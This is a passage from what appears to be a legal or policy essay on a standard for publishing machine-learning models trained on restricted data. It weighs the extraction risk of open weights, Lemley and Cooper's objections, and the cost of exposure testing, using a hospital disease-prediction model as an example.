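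Publishers of open weights would find the standard hardest to meet, because they can't rely on filters or recall a model. Lemley and Cooper object to treating published models more harshly than private ones, but their objection is weaker here because publication makes it much easier to extract a secret. It would still be unfair to demand proof that no future attack could succeed. A publisher could reduce its risk by leaving restricted data out of training, or by waiting until the time limit on any patterns expired. Licensing everything the model memorized would be difficult because, as Lemley and Cooper point out, nobody can afford to identify all of it.

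Researchers would have a way to publish models that a permanent ban keeps from release. A hospital could release a disease-prediction model after tests of how much it exposes each patient, instead of destroying it when the project ends. But a university team might not be able to afford those tests, and the hospital would have little reason to pay for them if it didn't benefit. Data custodians could help by running the tests themselves, as some British research environments have begun to do for simpler results.
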